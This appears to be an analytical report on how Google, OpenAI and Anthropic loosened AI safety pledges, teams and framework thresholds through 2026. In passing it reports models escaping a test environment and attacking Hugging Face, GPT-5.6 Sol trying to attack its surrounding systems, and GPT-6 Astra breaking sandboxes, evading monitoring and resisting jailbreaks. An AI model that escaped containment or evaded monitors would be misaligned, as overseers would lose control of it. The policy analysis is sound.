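Staff objected at every stage of the classified deal. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models in February 2026, more than 900 Google employees publicly urged Google to support Anthropic's position. About 250 signed Turner's petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had pledged never to support lethal autonomous weapons. On the day Google signed, over 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that otherwise harmful uses could occur without Google knowing or being able to stop them, as Financial Express' *‘We call on you,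 Sundar’* (2026) reported.

A protest had ended a contract in 2018, but this time Google kept the contract and some of the protesters left. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that staff now had limited leverage. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the defence contracts. Dean left in August, although according to Turner no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon deal. Hassabis stepped aside as head of DeepMind the same month. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that the change followed a wave of employee complaints and several prominent departures, but a flagship model at the laboratory was also months late.

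In October two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC why they had resigned. Kirsch said Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

### OpenAI's change of January 2024

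OpenAI had made a similar deletion a year before Google. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then published a shorter version that still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that it wanted rules that were easier to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect software from attack.

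The complaint that a rule was too blunt carries more weight in OpenAI's case than in Google's. A ban on all military use could stop an army hospital from summarising patient records, and OpenAI kept its narrower ban on weapons. Google had never banned military work in general, and it deleted the part of its pledge about weapons. OpenAI's rule also covered what customers could do with its products, while Google's covered what Google itself could build. Despite its remaining ban, OpenAI soon moved into weapons work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on systems to defend against drones.

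### The five questions applied to Google

The pledge had changed at least one decision, on JEDI, but it is harder to show that it was about to change another. No public document identifies a contract that the list was blocking in February 2025. Google was rebuilding its defence business at the time, in competition with Amazon and Microsoft, and five months later it signed a contract for prototypes that included "warfighting" uses. But the old test looked at a technology's principal purpose, and a general-purpose model might have passed it, so Google may have been able to sign even that contract with the list in place.

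The pledge could also lose Google business by making it look unreliable. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they feared it might back out again. Removing a public promise not to build weapons would be a natural way to reassure them, although nobody has shown that this was Google's motive.

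Google made the change fifteen days after President Trump took office. Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, and Pichai had attended the inauguration. These events suggest that the new administration may have influenced the decision, but a change of government is also an ordinary reason for a company to review its policies.

Under the revised text, Google can design a weapon if it judges the benefits large enough. The 2018 list prohibited this whatever the benefits, and Google did not replace it with anything equally strong. Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, but that document covers dangerous capabilities, model theft and systems that undermine human control. It does not limit what Google may build for an army. Weighing benefits against harms is also hard for classified work, as Turner observed, because Google cannot weigh the harms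 of uses it never learns about. It could still weigh a contract as a whole before signing, using its best guess about what the customer will do.

Google gave reasons for its new principles but did not acknowledge what it had removed. Manyika and Hassabis mentioned no approval from anyone outside the company. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

Re-decoupling is therefore the best description of what Google did, but it depends on the list having stood in the way of Google's plans, and the evidence for that is circumstantial. Google's classified contract would at least show what the company has since agreed to do. When Biddle wrote in September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over the contract.

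## Removing the people and resources: OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power for research on controlling future AI. The promise is still on its website, unlike the weapons pledge that Google deleted, but the team OpenAI set up to do the research lasted only ten months.

A promise can lapse like this because it depends on the people who carry it out. If the company turns down their requests for money or chips, reassigns their manager or moves them to other teams, the promise stops affecting decisions even though its wording hasn't changed. The lapse may go unnoticed even inside the company, because the people with the most reason to complain have left or now do other work.

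### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team's job was to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would do what people intend. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. Its methods for aligning existing models depended on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems.

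The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. The team would need ways to train this system on tasks that people find hard to judge and to search it for hidden faults. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its checks caught them. The team could not have followed this plan without the computing power.

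OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not any it acquired later. The post was less clear about who would receive that computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

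Many people thought the pledge was bigger than it was. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured over the next four years. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

### What 20% could have meant

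*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 in each of the four years, or 20% of one year's capacity spread over all four, according to one person familiar with the team's work. If that computing power could do 100 units of work in a year, the first reading would give the team 20 units a year, or 80 in all, and the second would give it only 20 in all. OpenAI could have provided those 20 units evenly, at 5 a year, or left most of them to the end, with 2 in each of the first three years and 14 in the fourth.

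On any of these readings, the pledge covered a shrinking fraction of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. For illustration, the table assumes that the total grows fivefold each year, a rate that does not come from OpenAI.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total, in units (assumed) | 20 units a year, as a share of the total | 5 units a year, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
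| Second | 500 | 4% | 1% |
| Third | 2,500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 12,500 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| All four | 15,600 | 0.51% | 0.13% |

Many readers understood the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI used over the four years. That would come to 3,120 units, 39 times the amount under the more generous reading of what OpenAI wrote. The gap would be smaller if the total only doubled each year, but 20 units a year would still fall to 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

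The promise was also hardest to keep in the first year, when OpenAI disbanded the team. On the generous reading, the team could claim a fifth of OpenAI's computing power that year, in competition with everyone who wanted chips for products. By the third year, it could have claimed less than 1%.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 amount. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published an experiment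 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. One said that the team had been short from the beginning. Five others said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, lost his board seat, never returned to work, and had no further part in running the team. The team had depended on his standing to argue for its share of the chips.

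Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

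Kahn's report contains no budget figures, and its sources were anonymous. They had reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. (Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.) But Leike complained about the shortage under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment, so it is reasonable to accept that the team got much less than it expected.

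The exact amount is less certain. A later New Yorker investigation put it at 1–2% of compute, according to a short summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means 1–2% of the 2023 amount in the first year, OpenAI fell well short of both the 20-unit and 5-unit readings. But it was on schedule if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

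OpenAI could therefore argue that it has not broken the pledge, since the four years run until July 2027 and it promised the computing power for a problem, not to a particular team. That argument is hard to refute, mostly because OpenAI wrote the pledge so loosely. But the pledge started to constrain OpenAI as soon as the team asked for chips that others wanted, and OpenAI responded by refusing the requests and later dissolving the team. This is re-decoupling, even though the wording never changed. If the source who described a shortage from the beginning is right, the pledge may never have influenced how OpenAI allocated its chips, and the case is closer to ordinary decoupling.

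### Two explanations for the disbanding

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theoretical ways of making future ones safe.

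There is a serious case for that approach, because researchers can learn things from a real model that they cannot learn by theorising about one nobody has built. But OpenAI had said in 2023 that the new team's work would be in addition to its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT. Moving staff and effort to current models gives up that additional work. In the summer of 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. The new commitment could be larger, since it is not tied to the 2023 amount, but OpenAI could also meet it with work it would have done anyway.

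Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that researchers who believed AI could be catastrophic would leave OpenAI only if the company had clearly abandoned the problem, since it was arguably the best place in the world to work on it. He rejected the explanation that OpenAI had simply closed an obsolete division, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. He also thought ten months was far too short for OpenAI to have honestly changed its mind about the danger.

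Salib's argument works better for Leike than for Sutskever, whose position was already very difficult after he voted to fire his chief executive. Leike joined Anthropic that same month to continue similar research, so OpenAI was evidently not the only good place for it. His move is still evidence that he found OpenAI a poor place for that work, but it does not show that, as Salib's title suggests, OpenAI had stopped caring about safety altogether.

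### AGI Readiness and mission alignment

OpenAI broke up a second team in October 2024. Miles Brundage was the senior adviser to its executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When he resigned, OpenAI moved the members of his AGI Readiness team to other groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left on good terms, saying he wanted more independence and that the limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive.

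Some of the team's projects went to Joshua Achiam, who was setting up a mission alignment team. Altman had announced that team in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded it too and reassigned its seven employees, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist", and by August he had left the company.

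If a company moves work to a new team, closes that team, and then loses the person who led it, it becomes hard to tell who is still responsible for the work. That is a real drawback of repeated reorganisation, even if every move was sensible when OpenAI made it. But neither team had a published pledge like the one behind Superalignment, which specified an amount and a period, so closing them removed people who might have given executives unwelcome advice but did not clearly weaken a particular commitment.

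### Does the preparedness team still exist?

The preparedness team matters more for OpenAI's written commitments. It assesses models for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on those assessments.

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research role in July 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by the spring of 2025. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

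In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a memo, seen by Wired, in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Chen said in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

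The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the memo about the wider reorganisation came before the disclosure, so OpenAI did not start merging safety with research in response to it.

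OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The spokesperson added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the Financial Times' account, apologised for inaccurate information. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

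Other outlets did not go as far as Engadget. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added OpenAI's denial to her story but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. She also noted that both sides agreed OpenAI had divided responsibility by subject, and she had found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The main dispute is whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI's statement did not name a new head of preparedness or make clear whether the three research leaders and their staff work as one group or in separate teams under the same boss.

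OpenAI removed the team's dedicated head, and Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself. Many headlines overstated the change by reporting that OpenAI had abolished the team.

### Spreading safety work or sidelining it

OpenAI says the new structure makes safety stronger. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This could well be true. A separate safety team may first see a model a few weeks before launch, when the design is fixed and sales staff have promised customers a date. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training the model can notice a problem months earlier, while it is still easy to fix. Being separate also did not guarantee resources for the Superalignment team, which had famous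 leaders but still could not get the chips it wanted.

But the same researcher may now answer to a manager whose main goal is to ship the model. Work that will only be useful in several years has to compete with fixing faults that customers are complaining about today. Some dangers also involve more than one specialty. When a model escapes a security test and attacks another company, the cyber specialists might treat it as a hacking problem and the self-improvement specialists as a control problem, and each group could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. Someone senior has to consider both sides of the problem together. At OpenAI that person is now Jain, but in July she reported to an executive who is responsible for research as well as safety.

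OpenAI's critics often cite the people who have left, but resignations don't show what happened to the safety work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and safety among the summer's departures, along with Achiam and a former leader of safety teams. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time, so some of the turnover was a general change of management before an expected stock market listing.

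Computing budgets would be better evidence of whether OpenAI had only spread safety work around. If it had, the computing power for that work should have stayed level or grown after each team closed, and managers should have refused fewer requests for it. OpenAI could publish the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety without revealing how many chips it owns, provided it said what it was counting as safety. In the Superalignment case, managers refused requests before OpenAI dispersed the staff, so integration cannot explain those refusals.

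Headcount can also help distinguish a reorganisation, which moves people to other teams, from an exodus, in which they leave the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Over the same period, OpenAI grew from roughly 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count depends on whose work he regarded as AGI safety. But a fall of nearly half is too large for transfers to explain, unless many of the people he left out were still doing the same work under other titles.

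The most useful evidence would show who can stop a release. Chen promised safety staff a larger part in shaping launch decisions, but staff who help shape a decision can still be overruled. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, but it relies on staff to report what the tests found. To show that the reorganisation had strengthened safety, OpenAI could name the person who must approve each kind of risk before a launch, say who can overrule that person, and publish how often this has happened. If the research leaders under Jain have delayed a launch that the product side wanted, they have real authority, whether or not their team is called a preparedness team.

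## Narrowing thresholds, tests and safeguards in the text

OpenAI can weaken its written preparedness policy without reassigning the staff who apply it. A safety framework names the dangers a company will test for, how it will test for them, the capability level at which it must act, and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches that level. The company can edit any of these without changing the framework's title.

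Suppose a company promises to check every model for help with biological weapons, and to block that help before release if a novice could use it. The company could later limit the check to models it calls "frontier". It could act only when a model can guide someone with no training at all, which is harder and so happens later. It could test the finished product, which refuses dangerous questions, instead of a version with the refusals removed. Or it could promise "appropriate" protection instead of promising to block the help. Each edit changes only a few words, and someone who read only the new version would not notice the change.

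OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made edits of this kind, often in the same revisions that made other rules stricter.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and do AI research unaided. OpenAI was to grade each model on the same tests with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

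OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. A model now reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
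| Release | Only if the model scores medium or below with safeguards | At High or Critical, only if OpenAI judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the model scores high or below with safeguards | At Critical, OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only |
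| Self-replication | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Research only |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tested for each kind of misuse | Tested where expected access calls for it, such as when OpenAI publishes the weights |
| Tests during training | Included every doubling of effective compute | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them |
| Outside audits of test results | Promised, at intervals OpenAI would set | Optional outside evaluations, if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |

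OpenAI said it was dropping "low" and "medium" because it had not used them operationally. This is odd, because two months earlier, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) had repeated that it could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. But dropping "medium" did not by itself make release easier, since "medium or below" and "below high" are the same threshold.

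How OpenAI judges its safeguards changed more. Under the old rule, staff had to rerun the dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and get a low enough score. Under the new one, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and says whether it is confident in them. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

OpenAI had some reason to call the old method flawed. Repeating a test can show whether a model refuses to answer, but not whether monitors would catch a persistent attacker or whether a banned user could open another account. But OpenAI did not quantify "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new version clearly better structured than the old one. It also found that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed, and so committed OpenAI to little.

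Press coverage overstated the change to OpenAI's release rule. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. But the 2023 rule already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored high before safeguards were applied, provided the safeguards brought it down to medium. OpenAI did add an exception that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones.

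### Thresholds that moved in both directions

OpenAI also rewrote the capabilities a model needs to reach each level. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical had been to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only in many well-protected critical systems. That definition is easier to meet, so this part of the framework became stricter.

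The threshold for AI research moved the other way. In 2023 a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that training needs. Since 2025 it must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Finding a single twofold saving could have stopped development under the 2023 version but not under the 2025 one. If OpenAI relied on the speed criterion, AI would have to accelerate its research for months before the model met the threshold.

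OpenAI's changes on biological weapons were mixed. It fixed the comparison at the tools available in 2021, so it cannot argue that a model falls below the threshold because other recent AI models offer the same help. But a model no longer reaches High by enabling an expert to develop a new threat. OpenAI had included that criterion in 2023 because it saw even a weak new weapon as an early sign of catastrophic ones. The 2025 version mentions new threats only at Critical, and if a human expert is involved, the threat must be highly dangerous.

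### Persuasion and the five criteria

The 2023 framework rated a model high for persuasion if it could match a person able to change opinion nationwide, and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI used a high persuasion score as its first example of how the release rule worked.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, bans on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI can use these measures to stop propagandists it catches, but a model's persuasion score can no longer delay its launch.

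The removal followed from five criteria that OpenAI introduced, all of which a danger must meet to be tracked. There must be a plausible route from the AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way or at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to put right.

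OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and that many of the problems involved needed solutions across society. It did not go through the criteria one by one. Its definition of severe harm covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a model that helped to steal an election might fall outside it, however effective that help was.

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who was not authorised to speak publicly defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and a vaguer danger than a cyberattack. That is a fair point about elections, which no laboratory test can reproduce, but in 2023 OpenAI had outlined some usable tests, such as measuring whether a model's articles changed more minds than human-written ones.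 Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried more generally about companies downgrading risks just as their models "seem to be inching up" on them.

OpenAI's requirement that it be able to measure a danger affects more than persuasion. OpenAI put several dangers that did not meet its criteria into new "research categories", including self-replication, nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. It promises to study these dangers and lists possible responses. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal human instruction would have been rated critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the score. In 2025, the listed response was to start tracking self-replication.

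OpenAI gave a better reason for moving nuclear weapons out of the categories that have a release rule. It said that outsiders cannot fully study the subject because the key information is classified. But difficulty in measuring the risk leaves it unclear how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI now treats that difficulty as grounds for having no rule.

### Fewer tests and optional auditors

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. It can stop a model from refusing requests or make it better at one task. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, because an attacker might create one. Since 2025, it has promised to test a version that hardly ever refuses, equipped with the best available software tools. It mentions fine-tuning as a step to take if it plans to publish the model's weights.

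Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the framework. OpenAI's position makes sense for people who can use a model only through ChatGPT, since they cannot retrain it. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model, that change may call for a new assessment under the 2025 version. But this does not address the risk that someone steals the weights and fine-tunes them.

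OpenAI also stopped promising to test whenever a model's effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better methods, had more than doubled. It now tests before deployment, and during training if its forecasts suggest severe danger. OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the compute trigger. When explaining in the same document why it now released models more often, it noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training. That might make compute a poorer warning sign, but it would be a reason to add another trigger rather than remove this one, and the 2023 version already had a trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs.

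OpenAI introduced automated tests to keep up with its faster release schedule, and slower expert studies are done when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the framework update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

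The change to audits is clearer. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent outsiders would audit its test results by reproducing them or checking the methods. It now says it will bring in outside evaluators if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible. The old promise was limited because OpenAI controlled how often the audits happened, but OpenAI could not have skipped them indefinitely and still claimed to be following its framework.

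### What OpenAI made stricter

The 2023 framework said little about models that cause harm inside the company that built them. Its main rule required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. The 2025 version requires safeguards against misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally. AI Lab Watch thought this much better than the old rule but found the suggested safeguards inadequate.

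OpenAI also set out the security controls it would apply to every High model, including outside security audits. It promised a written report on whether the safeguards worked, a review of the framework at least once a year, and a process for investigating suspected violations. Employees gained the right to ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These are real additions, and some would be expensive to carry out.

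### What the change log left out

The 2025 framework ends with a log of twelve changes, including the removal of persuasion, the new status of nuclear weapons, the end of the low and medium levels, the exception for rivals' releases, and a lower priority for the yearly safety drills OpenAI had planned.

It omits that outside audits had become optional and that OpenAI had dropped the test at each doubling of compute. It also omits the loss of two other promises: a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic dangers that nobody had yet put on the list, and monthly reports to OpenAI's leaders and board. The higher threshold for AI research is missing too. The narrower testing of fine-tuned models falls under an entry about OpenAI giving "more detail" on its methods.

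OpenAI introduced the log as a list of key changes and did not claim it was complete. But most of the changes it left out reduced OpenAI's obligations, and OpenAI's post announcing the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the revision's changes as "targeted improvements". Readers would have had to compare the old and new versions of the framework to find the changes missing from the log.

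OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it was revising the thresholds just before it expected to reach some of them. The new way of judging safeguards looks like honest revision, because the old one could not serve its purpose and OpenAI explained what was wrong with it. On the evidence available, making audits optional is re-decoupling, because OpenAI removed an obligation that was about to become important, put nothing equally strong in its place and did not announce the change.

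### GPT-6 Astra under both versions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the effect of the rewriting. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra did (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model two days later.

The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 newer flaws. While working on it, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-run trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary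 user's account.

Under the 2025 version, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both during development and before release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards met this requirement, so the rule allowed the release. It had paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August under new security requirements. It also limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

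It is less clear that OpenAI met the rule on development. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but sets out detailed security controls only for High. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, it was still promising to do so in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that the controls it described that month were the missing Critical standard.

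Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would first grade Astra without safeguards. OpenAI's summary of its findings closely follows the newer definition of critical, which covers finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems. The old wording referred to "all software projects", and a browser and an operating system fall short of that, so Astra might have rated only high. It would still have rated critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal, a test that appears in both versions.

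Either way, Astra would then have to score medium or below with its safeguards on. A medium score allows a model to cut the time a skilled attacker needs for important tasks by more than half, but not to develop high-value attacks on hardened targets by itself. If testers asked the public version to develop such attacks, it would probably refuse and therefore pass.

But the 2023 framework called for a "worst known case", which should include attempts to trick the model. When OpenAI tested such attempts to get prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's refusals. If attempts were independent and refusal were the only barrier, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI has other barriers, including classifiers and account monitoring, so the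 real chance should be much lower. The grade would depend on how hard testers tried and how many of those barriers they had to get past.

OpenAI noted in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted people might count as a safeguard. But limiting access does not change what the model does in a test, so the version of Astra given to testers with access to the advanced functions could score as high as an unprotected one. This illustrates why OpenAI thought the old method was flawed.

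The first version also required reliable evidence that a critical model would not start such tasks on its own. OpenAI ran tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures in these tests does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes escape the company's monitoring when testers told it to try.

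The 2023 framework would have required OpenAI to produce a score that could have blocked Astra. The 2025 version abolished that score, so outsiders cannot check whether Astra would have passed.

### Anthropic's smaller edits

Anthropic's changes before its 2026 rewrite were narrower, and it explained some of them well. In October 2024 it published a review of its first year under the RSP (Anthropic, 2026). It reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required.

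Anthropic said the three extra days had allowed its staff to produce better tests, and that none of the lapses had posed more than a minimal risk to safety. In version 2.0 it extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work. That reason is believable, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but a three-day delay would justify an extra week, and Anthropic added three months. It also said the review had taught it to make the policy more flexible, which loosens the rules, and to keep better track of its own compliance, which helps to enforce them. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a breach that outsiders would probably never have found.

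Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025. In the original policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. By the time it had a model that needed ASL-3 protections, it would have to know how to recognise one that needed ASL-4. Writing the tests in advance would prevent the company from adjusting them to suit the results. Anthropic dropped this promise and instead committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

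Anthropic justified the change in the policy's changelog by saying that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, so defining whole levels in advance would add needless complexity. That is a reasonable criticism of the numbering, since two tests for the same level may well be unrelated, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not promise to write each test in advance. The same revision, made seven weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic had described more of the dangers beyond ASL-3, but it no longer had to define the tests for them by a set point.

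Anthropic changed a footnote in version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, eight days before that activation. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before the change, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Afterwards it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, a skilled employee who planned to sell the weights to a criminal gang.

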